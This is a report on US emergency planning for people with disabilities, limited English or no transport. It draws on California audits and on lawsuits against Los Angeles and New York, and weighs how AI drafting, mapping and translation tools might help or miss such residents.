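# Emergency planning for people with disabilities, limited English or no transport: past failures and the use of AI planning tools

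## How emergency plans are made and where AI is used

In emergency planning, a government decides before a flood, wildfire or other disaster who will warn residents, how they will leave and where they will stay. In the United States, this planning starts with counties, cities and towns. Their plans rely on a few standard measures: alerts sent to mobile phones, orders to drive out by a named road, and cots in school gymnasiums. Access and functional needs are needs that these measures do not meet, such as those arising from disability, age, limited English or lack of transport.

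The term describes a need rather than a medical condition. A wheelchair user with an adapted van may need no help from the county during an evacuation, whereas a healthy adult without a car needs a ride. California law nevertheless defines the population by listing groups. Section 8593.3 of the state's Government Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers people with developmental, intellectual or physical disabilities, chronic conditions or injuries. It also covers people with limited English proficiency (the official US term for speaking or reading English less than very well), older adults, children, people living in institutions, and people who are pregnant, homeless, on low incomes or dependent on public transport. These groups overlap, and together they include a large part of any county's population. A planner who added them up would still not know how many buses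 with wheelchair lifts to hire, or how many interpreters and in which languages.

The same section requires each county to address, in its emergency plan, how its communications, evacuation and sheltering serve this population. This requirement applies only when the county next updates its plan, and the county must then also involve representatives of the people concerned. *Updates to County Emergency Plan Legislation* (2026), a fact sheet from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, lists community members, social service agencies, nonprofits and transport providers among these representatives.

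### The plan and the six steps

An emergency operations plan is a local government's main plan for emergencies and sets out who does what. It consists of a base plan and annexes. The base plan describes local hazards, lists the planners' assumptions, explains how the government intends to act and assigns responsibilities. Each annex covers one function, such as evacuation, or one hazard, such as a flood or power cut.

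The assumptions take up little space in the document, but much of the plan depends on them. A planner may be right that most residents will leave in private vehicles, and may therefore never arrange buses for the rest. The plan is then implicitly written for a default resident who drives, walks, hears, owns a phone and reads the main language.

The standard American guidance on writing emergency operations plans is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101. Version 3.0, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (FEMA, 2021), replaced a 2010 version, and a later edition with the same title (FEMA, 2025) is dated May 2025. Practitioners still teach the guide's six-step process. For example, *Emergency Management 101 Toolkit* (Bernal, Chamorro and colleagues, 2026) recommends it to small municipalities. The guide is advice, and no jurisdiction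 has to rewrite an existing plan because of it. It carries more weight in California, where Cal OES must review every county's plan by January 2028 and considers, among other things, whether the plan substantially conforms to the guide.

Emergency planning begins with forming a team. Bernal and colleagues put police, fire and ambulance services, public works and health officials in the core team, led by the emergency manager if the municipality has one. Advocates for older people and for people with disabilities or other access and functional needs join as stakeholders outside the core team.

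The team then has to understand the hazards and the people exposed to them. FEMA's method for assessing hazards is the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, in which planners choose the threats, specify a place and time for each, and set targets for what the community must be able to do. To understand the population, Bernal and colleagues suggest the federal Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool, which officials can use to map population characteristics over infrastructure.

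In the third step, the team sets goals and objectives. An objective might be to clear a flood zone within twelve hours. The wording matters because a county that aims to move only 90% of the zone's residents could meet its objective and still leave behind everyone who cannot leave without help, if they make up one resident in ten. In the fourth step, the team develops the plan by comparing ways to reach the objectives, choosing among them, and working out the staff, vehicles and supplies needed.

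Planners write the finished document only in the fifth step. They check it against the objectives and the law, then take it to senior officials, whose signed statement at the front gives it legal authority. The last step, implementing and maintaining the plan, is ongoing. Staff train on the plan and exercise it, often at a "tabletop" session where officials talk through an imagined disaster, and then revise it. Bernal and colleagues advise a review every year, or every quarter where things change fast. After an exercise or a real emergency, the agency should also write an after-action report on what worked and what did not. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Emergency Management Performance Grant Program* (2026) calls for such reports from agencies that spend its grants on exercises, and requires those exercises to include practice in sending public alerts.

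FEMA holds that the planning process and the relationships it builds are as important as the written plan. If so, a tool that produces the document faster speeds up only one of the six planning steps, and arguably not the one where planners overlook people with access and functional needs.

### Who has time to plan

Many local agencies have few staff to do this planning. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), the most comprehensive count of these agencies so far, found that more than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one permanent full-time employee. Many local directors work part-time or hold another job, and a notable share are volunteers. The smallest staffs are in rural areas, in municipalities, and in places with small populations or few past disasters.

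Argonne National Laboratory ran the local survey from August 2024 to March 2025 and identified 7,164 jurisdictions to ask. Nearly 24% responded, according to *EM Capacity Study* (2025), a summary by the International Association of Emergency Managers, which took part in the work. Because the survey was voluntary and about three-quarters of the jurisdictions didn't respond, its exact figures are uncertain. They could well overstate local capacity, since volunteer directors with no staff are the least likely to have had time to respond.

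FEMA expected to award about $337 million in 2026 through the grant programme that supports planning, exercises and emergency managers' salaries. The 56 states and territories share this money, which can cover at most half the cost of what it funds.

*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held with emergency managers between December 2025 and March 2026. Officials from small jurisdictions said they lacked the time to write the plans they needed. A city official had more than 100 plans to keep track of, and another participant described leafing through a 120-page plan during an incident. Software that drafts, translates or summarises text has an obvious appeal for an office with only one employee.

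### Five kinds of AI planning tool

An AI planning tool is any AI system that helps a government estimate need, allocate resources, prepare warnings, or write and test a plan. There are five kinds, which work quite differently and so can fail in different ways.

Tools that estimate and map need combine records about places and people, such as census tables, hazard maps and the outcomes of earlier disasters. A statistical model learns from past cases which characteristics go with which outcomes, then gives each neighbourhood a score or an estimated number of people who will need help. Planners usually see the results as a coloured map.

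Evacuation simulation and resource allocation tools start from a model of the road network. The simulation sends imagined households along the roads and computes how long the area takes to empty. An optimisation program then searches for the routes, traffic-signal timings or vehicle assignments that best meet the planner's objective, commonly the shortest total time.

Many translation and alerting tools now use a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to draft warnings, shorten them and translate them. Other software then sends the warnings to phones, sirens and broadcasters. Alerting products may also use AI to detect fires or floods.

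Planners can use a language model to help draft an emergency operations plan. The planner gives the model instructions and, ideally, the old plan and some local data, and the model writes text based on these and on patterns learned in training. It can also compare an existing plan with a list of requirements. One jurisdiction in the Aspen Digital workshops uses a model in this way and has an experienced planner check the output. FEMA has also run its own drafting pilot.

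Public chatbots answer residents' questions directly. When someone asks, for example, where the nearest open shelter is, the software searches official documents for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write a reply. A chatbot without this search relies only on its training data, which cannot include a shelter that opened that morning.

Except for chatbots, these tools give their output to an official, who decides whether to act on it. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a market study by the research organisation RAND, found the same division in products for warning and evacuation: AI detects hazards, models them, drafts messages and finds routes, while fixed rules or humans still do most of the work of sending alerts, issuing orders and physically moving people. Someone still has to provide lift-equipped buses, even when a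 tool better forecasts who needs them.

### How far governments use these tools

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 products with some potential use in emergency management, from 717 companies. Of these, 53% are for disaster response, 36% for recovery and 12% for preparedness, which includes planning. The preparedness products are the least specialised. Companies designed 19% of them for emergency management, and another 14% have a documented use in it. The remaining two-thirds or so are general products that might be useful.

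The number of products for each task within those categories is more relevant to people with access and functional needs. Of the nine preparedness tasks that the RAND team defined, risk assessment and hazard identification have among the most products, while community engagement, plan coordination and exercises have among the fewest. In response, shelter and mass care is one of the five tasks, out of twenty, with the fewest products. Every task has at least nine products, but companies have built the most for tasks where the data already exist and the emergency management office is the buyer.

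These figures describe what companies offer. The RAND team worked almost entirely from public information, much of it the companies' own, and did not observe which products local governments use or how well they perform. Its search, which relied partly on language models, favoured companies with a strong online presence. The evidence it gathered suggests that most state and local emergency management offices are at the earliest stage of adoption, and that those further along are mostly larger and better funded. One-person offices, which have the most to gain from saved labour, are therefore among the least likely to have bought anything. Most products would also require technical integration and a working internet connection.

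Some staff also use AI tools that their organisations have not bought. The 49 participants in the Aspen Digital sessions, who came from 37 organisations, mentioned language models more often than any other use of AI. They listed research, note-taking, translation, incident planning and exercise scenarios as uses. Some had a model that their employer had approved. Others, or their staff, used one through personal accounts. Participants who used personal accounts themselves told Greenberg and Anderson that they entered only public information, because they did not fully understand how the companies store their data. Participants whose organisations had approved no model worried about how their teams might be using one, and particularly that less experienced colleagues would miss its mistakes. One official, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, has language models do research overnight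 for the plans he works on during the day.

The workshops cannot show how common these practices are, because the 49 participants were invited and are not a representative sample of the profession. They do show that language models have entered planning work without being bought or tested, and in some places without a policy. Participants named 40 promising uses for AI, with analysis for decision-making and help with plans near the top. The list includes translation, call centres and sheltering, but no item mentions disability or transport for residents without cars. The Markle Foundation funded both the workshops and the RAND study as part of an initiative to spread AI in emergency management, so the label "promising" comes from a programme with a stake in adoption, though the RAND team did its research independently.

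Most of what auditors, courts and researchers have established about plans that left people out, including a 2019 California state audit, predates the use of AI tools in planning. Claims about how AI would repeat or prevent such failures are therefore mostly inferences from how the tools work, and researchers have tested only some of them. Such inferences can be strong. If an evacuation model assumes every household has a car, its clearance time leaves out the households without one, which is clear without a field trial. But only observation can show whether planners who read that clearance time notice the omission and order buses anyway.

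## What went wrong and which causes recur

American emergency agencies struggled to inform, evacuate or shelter people with access and functional needs in at least nine disasters between the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Irma in 2017. The California State Auditor lists these disasters in *California Is Not Adequately Prepared to Protect Its Most Vulnerable Residents* (2019), a review of how three counties had planned for such residents. That review and two federal court rulings, against Los Angeles in 2011 and New York in 2013, document in detail what planners left out. The evidence on how many people died as a result is much weaker.

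### What the death figures can show

The California State Auditor cites a United Nations figure that people with one of these needs can be two to four times as likely to die in a natural disaster as other people. The auditor does not say which countries or disasters the figure covers, or how it was calculated.

To calculate such a ratio, a researcher needs the death rate among disabled residents of the affected area and the rate among all other residents. This is possible only if someone counted the area's disabled residents beforehand and coroners recorded which of the dead were disabled, using a similar definition of disability.

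Age makes the result hard to interpret. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 20,000 are 65 or over. Disabled people make up 40% of the older residents and 10% of the younger ones, so there are 8,000 in each group. A flood kills ten in every thousand older residents and one in every thousand younger ones, and disability makes no difference to the risk within either group. Disabled residents still die at a rate of 5.5 per thousand, against about 2.3 for everyone else, because half of them are 65 or over, compared with one in seven of the other residents. The ratio is 2.4, well inside the UN's range, even though disability did not raise anyone's risk of dying.

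Researchers can separate the effects of disability from those of age by comparing disabled and non-disabled people of the same age. But many older people who cannot walk far, hear a siren or drive at night are not recorded as disabled, so analysts will attribute their deaths to age alone.

Most of the American figures are shares of the dead, which are easier to obtain than death rates. Hurricane Katrina killed an estimated 1,800 or more people in 2005. The Department of Homeland Security reported that 71% of those who died in Louisiana were over 60, and the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, reported that a disproportionate number had disabilities. The pattern was similar among 17 people killed by the 2025 Eaton fire in Los Angeles County. Their median age was 77, and at least a third had an impairment that affected their mobility. Assemblymember Rhodesia Ransom cited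 these newspaper figures at a California legislative hearing in March 2025, transcribed in CalMatters' *Joint Legislative Audit* (2025). Calculating risk from these shares would require the number of older and disabled people who lived in the fire's path.

Neither Cal OES nor California's Department of Public Health tracked deaths from natural disasters, so the state auditor read the death records herself. Her staff collected the files of everyone who had died in a natural disaster over five years from the coroners and medical examiners of the three counties. All the deaths were from wildfires.

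| County | Deaths | Possible need noted in the record | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butte | 85 | 13 | 67 |
| Sonoma | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Ventura | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 114 | 20 | 88 |

The last two columns overlap, so adding them can count the same person twice. In Sonoma they total 25, one more than the number of deaths, so at least one person there was both over 65 and recorded as having a possible need.

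California law includes older adults among people with access and functional needs, so all 88 of those aged 65 or over qualify by age alone. The coroners' records show a need in only 20 cases. They probably understate need, because a coroner investigates how someone died and may have no reason to note that the person used a walking frame or had no car. The auditor warned that she could count only what the reports mentioned. In Butte, the records show a need for 15% of the dead, while census data classify 17% of the county's residents as disabled. Those figures alone would suggest that disabled people were at no extra risk, which is unlikely in a fire where nearly four in five of the dead were 65 or over.

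The table is therefore an example of invisibility, meaning that people are missing from the data, assumptions or discussions used to make a plan. This also matters for AI planning tools that learn from past disasters, because a statistical model trained on these records would probably learn that age predicts death in a wildfire and that disability hardly does. Nobody has reported training a model on these files, but any model that uses death records to measure harm would have the same problem.

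### Three counties and their fires

The state legislature's audit committee had asked for a review of three counties with recent disasters, and the auditor chose Sonoma, Ventura and Butte. A group of fires struck Sonoma in October 2017, the Thomas Fire began in Ventura that December, and the Camp Fire in Butte in November 2018 became the deadliest wildfire in California's history. Her staff compared each county's plans with guidance from FEMA, Cal OES and other bodies, read records of the emergency response, and interviewed officials and local organisations that serve people with access and functional needs.

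This design limits the conclusions that can be drawn in two ways. State law did not then require counties to have emergency plans, so the auditor measured the counties mostly against official advice and drew no conclusions about legal fault. She also selected the counties because they had suffered terrible fires, so they do not represent all 58 California counties, and none was well prepared enough to serve as a comparison.

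Butte's plans for warning, evacuation and sheltering dated from February 2011, more than seven years before the Camp Fire. Sonoma had only a draft sheltering plan, and Ventura had no plans for any of the three. None of the three counties had assessed its population's needs, consulted people with a wide range of those needs, or arranged accessible transport in advance.

Some of these gaps led directly to failures during the fires. Butte and Sonoma relied on phone systems that reach landlines, but reach mobile phones only if their owners have signed up. About half of Butte's calls and 60% of Sonoma's failed to connect. Both counties had access to a federal system that can reach every mobile phone in an area. Butte said it tried to use the system but the message failed to send, and its staff admitted they had never tested the software. Sonoma's emergency managers had decided in advance not to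 use it, partly because they feared a mass alert would cause traffic jams. All three counties sent evacuation messages only in English, although Ventura began sending alerts in Spanish on the tenth day.

Counties usually did better at the tasks they had prepared for. Ventura had written message templates before the Thomas Fire, and its alerts almost always included the sender, the danger and what people should do. Butte had no templates, and its evacuation warnings never included the sender. But Butte had signed agreements with more than 25 local health care providers for accessible cots, medical staff and equipment, and county staff said these agreements brought supplies to the shelters sooner. It had no agreement for accessible showers, and the official in charge of shelters believed the showers took several days to arrive.

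These contrasts are the audit's best evidence that planning makes a difference, because they compare what happened with and without preparation in similar conditions, but they are not conclusive. The same Butte official said that California is generally short of accessible showers, so an agreement might not have produced them any faster.

The auditor also criticized Cal OES. In 2013 the legislature had required the agency to add advice on evacuating disabled people to the state's emergency plan, but six years later the plan still didn't include it. The agency had instead posted some guidance on a website, which the plan didn't mention. The guidance was on a page of almost 250 links, many with vague titles and none with a description.

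#### The counties' objections

All three counties disputed parts of the audit. Butte suggested that FEMA's guidance is of limited use in a catastrophic wildfire and to counties with little money. It also claimed to have taken many steps, but had no documents showing this. The auditor answered that FEMA wrote its guidance for all hazards and tells local governments to adapt it. She pointed out that Butte had adopted message templates in English, Spanish and Hmong during the audit.

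Sonoma objected partly because of the cost. Its director of emergency management estimated that following the advice would add at least 10% to spending on planning and preparedness, or roughly $360,000 based on its budget at the time. He also believed that no county in California did the population assessments FEMA recommends. If he was right, the auditor was holding these three counties to a standard that no county in the state met, which weakens the case for blaming them and suggests that the problem is general.

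In its formal reply, Sonoma cited its handling of the Kincade Fire of October 2019 as evidence that it had improved. The county evacuated more than 190,000 people, and nobody died. It sent 15 alerts through the federal mobile phone system and issued its messages in English and Spanish. During the fire and the power cuts around it, social workers individually contacted 2,748 clients of the county's home-care programme. The auditor was already completing her report and did not review this reply. The result is encouraging, but the account is the county's own, and comparing two fires cannot separate the effect of preparation from the effects of wind, terrain and time to escape.

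Ventura maintained that it had safely evacuated more than 200,000 people in three fires. By its count, four civilians died, two during clean-up and repair work and two while evacuating privately, and it said that none of these deaths resulted from poor planning for disabled residents. It preferred to organise each evacuation as the fire developed and doubted the value of counting people who would soon move or die. But it agreed to write down its approach to evacuation and to involve disabled residents more.

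The auditor accepted that nobody can determine whether different planning would have saved lives in these fires, but concluded that the gaps in planning had probably hindered the response. This uncertainty also affects Ventura's defence, because it is equally difficult to show that the gaps led to no deaths, particularly when Ventura's death records do not mention a single access or functional need.

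### Los Angeles and New York in court

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination, courts ask whether disabled residents have meaningful access to a service that the government provides to everyone, such as emergency planning. They can answer that without settling how many people died.

In January 2009 the organisation Communities Actively Living Independent and Free, with other plaintiffs, sued the city and county of Los Angeles on behalf of about 800,000 disabled people. According to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Communities Actively Living Independent and Free v. City of Los Angeles*, Judge Consuelo Marshall found in February 2011 that there were no plans to give disabled people the access to emergency warnings, evacuation, transport and shelter that other residents could expect. Officials had not established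 which shelters disabled people could use. The defendants argued that staff could make arrangements for individuals as the need arose. Marshall rejected this argument because an emergency plan is meant to reduce how much people have to improvise in a crisis.

In November 2011 the judge ordered the city to hire a consultant, review its plan and produce a new one within three years. The city appealed, then dropped the appeal. The claims against it ended in December 2014, after the expert delivered a final report and both sides agreed the work was complete. The county settled separately in 2013, agreeing to a six-year programme of improvements with outside consultants and a monitor. The court ended its supervision of the county in November 2018.

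These records establish that Los Angeles rewrote its plans, but the court had no occasion to test whether the new plans work better. The Eaton fire came six years after supervision of the county ended. The ages and impairments of those who died show that legal compliance is a weak guarantee of safety. They do not prove that the settlement failed, because nobody knows how many people would have died under the old arrangements.

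New York's case was different because the city already planned on a large scale. Its Office of Emergency Management had more than 200 employees, and the evidence at trial included over twenty separate plans. *The Right to Be Rescued*, a law journal article, recounts that Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012, days before the court allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all disabled New Yorkers. The trial the following March therefore examined plans the city had just used.

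In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2013), Judge Jesse Furman praised much of New York City's work as outstanding but found the city liable on three main points. Its plans did not ensure that disabled people could evacuate, provide enough accessible shelter, or tell disabled people which accessible services existed and where to find them. According to Disability Rights Advocates' *Federal Judge Rules New York City's Inadequate Disaster Plans Discriminate Against Hundreds*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, city officials admitted at trial that they had no plan specifically for evacuating disabled people.

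Furman found no evidence that the city had meant to discriminate. But the law also covers what an earlier Supreme Court decision called "benign neglect", and it requires a government to make accommodations when a seemingly neutral rule excludes disabled people in practice. One witness, Tania Morales, used a motorised lift to get up and down the stairs at home and did not know how she could leave if the power failed. An instruction to evacuate would be useless to her in a power cut, even though it applied equally to her and her neighbours.

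The parties agreed on remedies in the *Stipulation of Settlement and Remedial Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2014). The city's obligations were due to end in May 2019. Progress was slower than planned, and the two sides extended some of the deadlines three times in 2018 and 2019 (Kempfer, Weeks and Brinn, *Brooklyn Center for Independence of the Disabled v. Bloomberg*, case summary, 2013, since updated).

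Los Angeles had no plan for its disabled residents and New York had many plans, but both cities failed to provide for evacuation and shelter. The number of plans is evidently a poor measure of preparedness. A language model could quickly have written the annex that Los Angeles lacked, but nobody had inspected the shelters, so the model would have had no accurate information about them to include.

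### What the reforms changed

In response to Katrina, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, which required FEMA and other federal departments to develop emergency guidelines that take disabled people into account. The Act also required states that receive federal preparedness money to report on their readiness every year. According to the California State Auditor, these reports cover items such as the share of local governments that have adopted the national incident management system, whether there is a training programme for it, and steps towards an inventory of resources. A state could do well on all of these even if its counties had no way to move people who cannot drive.

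California created an Office of Access and Functional Needs within Cal OES in 2008. The requirement that counties address these needs in their plans took effect in 2017, and the duty to involve representatives in 2020. Both apply only when a county next updates its plan, so a county that never revised an old plan could postpone compliance indefinitely.

The legislature passed three further laws after the audit. Assembly Bill 3267 (2020) required Cal OES to work with representatives of people with access and functional needs when it updates the state plan. It also extended the agency's deadline for completing an after-action report from 120 days, which one of its managers said it had never met, to 180 days. Assembly Bill 2386 (2020) introduced state reviews of at least ten county plans a year. Assembly Bill 580 (2021) required counties to submit their plans and set a January 2028 deadline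 for reviewing them all.

Legislators did not hold a hearing on the audit until 5 March 2025, more than five years later and in the aftermath of the Los Angeles fires. The three audited counties were invited but did not attend. Grant Parks, by then the state auditor, testified that the counties had generally updated their plans but had been "lukewarm" about passing local laws to set a schedule for future updates or guarantee a role for community groups. Cal OES had fully carried out two of his office's three recommendations, and the third was on hold until a new state plan, still in draft, was finished.

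Cal OES officials said they had reviewed 32 of the 58 county plans, using consultants with personal experience of disability, and that 20 of those counties had asked for an additional consultation on access and functional needs. The agency had also set up an advisory committee in 2020. Its members include Communities Actively Living Independent and Free, the organisation that had sued Los Angeles eleven years earlier.

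The system is weak because the agency cannot enforce its advice. Under questioning, Vance Taylor, who heads its Office of Access and Functional Needs, explained that a county must address the recommendations it receives but need not adopt them. Cal OES is not a regulator and has no power to check afterward what a county has done. Its training courses for local officials are also voluntary. The reviews may still do good, since a county that asks for advice presumably intends to use some of it. The legislators heard no evidence on whether reviewed plans perform better in a disaster than the ones they replaced.

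### Six causes

Six causes account for most of the failures in these cases. The grouping is this report's interpretation of what the auditor and judges found, not their own classification. The evidence is all American, and most of it is from California, so the grouping may not fit countries with different laws and ways of organising emergency services. The causes also reinforce one another. For example, Butte County's chief administrator thought the regional transit authority could supply vehicles on request, but the county had never estimated how many people would need them, so it could not know whether there were enough.

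Some people are missing from emergency plans because nobody has counted them. Even New York, with its large planning staff, worked with two very different totals for its disabled residents. A briefing paper for the city council put the number at 889,219, or 11% of the population. The coordinator responsible for their needs used a rule of thumb of 20%, or at least 1.6 million people in a city of more than eight million. If the city planned its accessible shelters for the lower figure and the higher one was correct, it would have a little over half the places it needed.

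Other people are known to one agency but not to the planner. Each of the three Californian counties runs a home-care programme for older and disabled people, and the staff keep lists of clients who would need help to evacuate. Butte and Ventura did not use these lists to write their plans, because officials believed that privacy law barred them from sharing the information with planners until an emergency began. The auditor replied that the programme could at least have told planners which neighbourhoods had many clients, without naming anyone. By 2019 Sonoma's human services department had committed to sending the emergency managers an updated list every week. An AI tool that combines data from several departments could do this work faster, but it would not have removed the obstacle in Butte and Ventura, which was a disagreement about what the law allows.

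A plan can also fail people whose needs differ from those of the typical resident. Butte County gave the auditor a list of 100 possible shelter sites, but it had checked only three of them for accessibility, in 2007. The list was adequate for evacuees who could climb steps, sleep on a low cot and use an ordinary shower, but a wheelchair user would have learned only on arrival whether a shelter was accessible. Marshall had identified the same failing in Los Angeles eight years earlier, which suggests that planners readily assume evacuees can use any shelter and have little reason to question this until someone complains.

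The fourth cause is a lack of representation in the planning itself. New York employed a special needs coordinator to speak up for disabled people within the emergency office. He testified that colleagues valued his advice, but he had no part in drafting the evacuation and sheltering plans, two of the areas where the city lost its case. Insurance Journal's *Judge* (2013), citing the ruling, reported that he had no staff and that his post was at the bottom of the office's organisation chart. When Sandy struck, he had already moved to another position and was doing both jobs. Cal OES made a similar mistake at state level by placing the same official on six of its seven planning committees to represent every kind of need. One of these committees produced guidance on public warnings that contained no specific methods for alerting people who are deaf.

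In other cases the plan mentions the people but provides nothing for them. Ventura had a contract for accessible toilets, but it covered only scheduled events and events lasting more than 30 days, so it was unlikely to be of any use in a wildfire. Some of the county's transport contracts offered bus tokens or passes. Money and supply are the difficulty here. Taylor told the legislators that no jurisdiction in California has enough accessible vehicles for everyone who would need one, so counties must make agreements with their neighbours. Finding the gaps in Ventura's arrangements required reading the contracts, because a person or language model checking only for the right headings or the word "accessible" would have passed them.

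Finally, planners leave people out when they test and revise their plans. Sonoma and Ventura both sent out English-only evacuation messages in 2017, and both told Cal OES in after-action reports that they had trouble communicating with people who did not speak English. Cal OES was supposed to combine such reports and pass on the lessons. Of the 65 California disaster proclamations from 2014 to 2018 that required a state report, 57 still had no completed report by the time of the audit, including those for the 2017 fires. In November 2018 Butte also sent its evacuation messages in English only. Its staff said they had been rushed, so they might have done the same even if they had received a state report. A language model can summarise hundreds of after-action reports in minutes, so the time needed to read them would no longer justify such a delay, but it can only pass on problems that somebody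 has written down.

Plans also go out of date because the population changes. Senator John Laird told the hearing that after a levee broke in the 1990s, when he was a county official, he spent a night with hundreds of people and could help because he spoke Spanish. When the levee broke again, about two years before the hearing, many evacuees spoke Mixtec or another indigenous Mexican language. The Spanish interpreters at the evacuation centre were no longer enough, and he did not think the local governments had noticed the change.

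## Choosing who takes part in planning

A Mixtec speaker on the planning team could have told officials that Spanish interpreters would no longer be enough. Emergency managers plan from what they and their colleagues already know, supplemented by maps and census tables. A table gives the number of disabled people in a district but does not show that one of them depends on a motorised stair lift, as a witness in the New York case did. People who depend on such arrangements can easily describe them if asked.

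It also matters when they join. A disabled resident who helps set the objectives can point out that a plan to clear 90% of a flood zone may leave her behind. If she first sees the plan as a finished draft, she can comment on the wording, but the planners have already chosen their objectives and counted their vehicles. FEMA therefore advises agencies to involve people with various access and functional needs in every part of the process.

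### Whom the three counties consulted

The California State Auditor asked Butte, Sonoma and Ventura who had helped write their plans. Butte and Sonoma said they had each met one or two organisations, and Sonoma had taken its draft to a meeting of one of them. Neither county could document this, and staff in both said their retention policies had required them to destroy the records. Sonoma's director of emergency management added that keeping such records is not an industry standard. Without them, nobody can check what the organisations advised or whether the planners acted on it.

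Sonoma also had a committee of representatives from various communities with access and functional needs. The director said his department had sought the committee's feedback on plans, including the draft plan for alerts. Its chair told the auditor that he knew about the draft but that the committee had played no part in it.

Ventura pointed to its emergency planning council, which includes a representative of nongovernmental organisations but only reviews and adopts plans and does not develop them. The county said a group of representatives had helped write a separate plan for access and functional needs in 2016. That group no longer existed, and the staff emergency manager did not know who had belonged to it. He questioned whether the county had many organisations representing disabled people, because he was not aware of them. According to census data, more than 91,000 disabled people lived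 in the county.

None of the counties claimed to have engaged communities with limited English proficiency, although these communities include more than 180,000 of their residents. The auditor's staff spoke to several community organisations in each county. Most said that the emergency management agency had never consulted them, and some had directly helped people with access and functional needs during the fires. The sample is small, but it shows that such organisations existed and were easy to find.

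At state level, the auditor concluded that having one Cal OES official represent every kind of need "may have contributed" to gaps in the agency's alerting guidance, such as the lack of advice on reaching deaf people. The official agreed that more experts would help, but he thought it impractical to put a representative of every need on every committee.

He has a point, since California's legal definition covers about a dozen groups, and the people in just one of them, those with limited English, speak many languages. A few members can still be effective if they have some authority. The auditor recommended that each county consult a committee of community groups, and that the committee present its own assessment of the emergency plan to the county's elected board. Its members could then raise a problem with the board even if the emergency manager had ignored it.

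### Australia's toolkit

Australia's National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) has turned this kind of advice into a procedure in its *Disability Inclusive Emergency Management Toolkit*, released in December 2024. The toolkit came out of research by the University of Sydney's Centre for Disability Research and Policy. The researchers examined existing Australian plans, discussed their findings with 92 people from government, emergency, disability and community organisations, and then developed the toolkit with 113 people. Two councils, Singleton in New South Wales and Adelaide Hills in South Australia, hosted sessions where disabled people and officials tried it out.

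The practical guide in the *Disability Inclusive Emergency Management Toolkit* sets three standards. Inclusive planning covers disabled people's part in the plan, strategic partnerships cover the organisations that support them, and accessible resourcing covers the vehicles, venues and skilled staff they may need. Each standard has four indicators, and a council rates itself on each standard as "initiate", "develop" or "lead".

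Planners begin by reading the standards and inviting disability organisations, service providers, utilities and emergency services to assess current practice with them. In the guide's example of a council at the lowest level, the plan groups disabled people with children and older people, and the council learns about disabled people's needs second-hand from service providers. It does not know which disability organisations work in its area, a problem Ventura also had.

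The partners then write an action plan with a few goals, dates and the names of the people responsible. For this council, a sensible goal is to find disabled people willing to take part and to listen to their experience of emergencies. The partners carry out the plan together, publish their progress, and use feedback from disabled residents to decide what to do next. Councils at higher levels have different problems. One depends too heavily on the disability groups it already knows, and another wants new representatives but must first teach them how emergency management works. The guide names no council in these cases, so the cases illustrate the method but are not evidence that it works.

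Disability and community organisations fill in a separate form about how prepared they are and what they could contribute. A planner might learn from it that a day centre owns three accessible minibuses, or that it has no plan for staying open in a flood.

The toolkit also draws on the Sydney team's work on person-centred preparedness, in which a disabled person makes an individual emergency plan, with help if needed. The plan starts from what the person can do, what support they use and what hazards they face, and it respects their right to make their own choices. The council could also use these plans to improve its own. If twenty people each expect to leave in the town's only wheelchair taxi, the council needs more vehicles, and it would be unlikely to learn this from a census table.

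The toolkit covers language much less than disability, and mainly in checklists about overlapping disadvantages. Councils also grade themselves, and the procedure takes staff time that an American agency with one employee may not have.

### Evidence that participation helps

FEMA maintains that a diverse team produces the most realistic and complete plans. This judgement comes from experienced practitioners and is soundly reasoned, but neither the audit nor the toolkit measures whether diverse teams plan better than others. The three Californian counties consulted few people and prepared poorly, but they were also short of money or busy with earlier disasters, so the audit does not show how much the limited consultation contributed. NEMA's own overview calls measuring the effect of inclusive planning on disabled people a critical step that has yet to be taken.

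Ventura County's experience suggests that participation can improve a written plan without changing the emergency response. In its 2016 plan, the county promised that warnings would be accessible to residents who did not speak English. It did not carry out key parts of the plan, and its first warnings in the Thomas Fire the following year were in English only.

California could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. Counties update their plans at different times, so for some years only some will have planned under the duty to involve representatives. Reviewers could score both sets of plans without knowing which was which, then compare how the counties perform in exercises. Counties that update early may be better run, so the reviewers would also need to score the plans those counties replaced.

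Until someone does this, the main reason to include people in planning is the information they provide. That is a good reason to consult them, but it gives a county no way to estimate how many lives doing so would save.

### Using AI to consult more people

British town planners have the opposite problem from the Californian counties, because they receive more comments than they can easily read. Consultations on local plans, which govern land use, can attract thousands of responses. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), from the UK's housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), describes weeks of reading and sorting before officers can begin their analysis. The ministry has since supported a pilot, described in its *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), in which AI helps to group and summarise responses.

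A tool called Plan AI also mapped where submissions came from, according to the University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI*. An emergency manager could use such a map to find and visit neighbourhoods that sent nothing. Summaries are riskier because, if the software ranks points by how many people raised them, a single comment about a stair lift in a power cut will probably be lost among hundreds about traffic. Planners could have the software list rare comments separately, and could check a sample of its summaries against the original submissions.

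These tools are of little use to a county that has received no comments, and translation would help it more. An office with no Hmong-speaking staff could use a language model to translate an invitation and interpret at a meeting. Mistakes at a meeting are less dangerous than in an evacuation order because participants can ask what someone meant. Drafting and note-taking tools could also free the staff hours needed to hold the meeting, though a manager would have to set those hours aside.

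### Language models playing residents

Some researchers and companies use language models to simulate the public. A developer describes a person, such as a 72-year-old wheelchair user without a car, and the model generates the answers that person might give to questions. Software can repeat this for thousands of invented residents in an afternoon.

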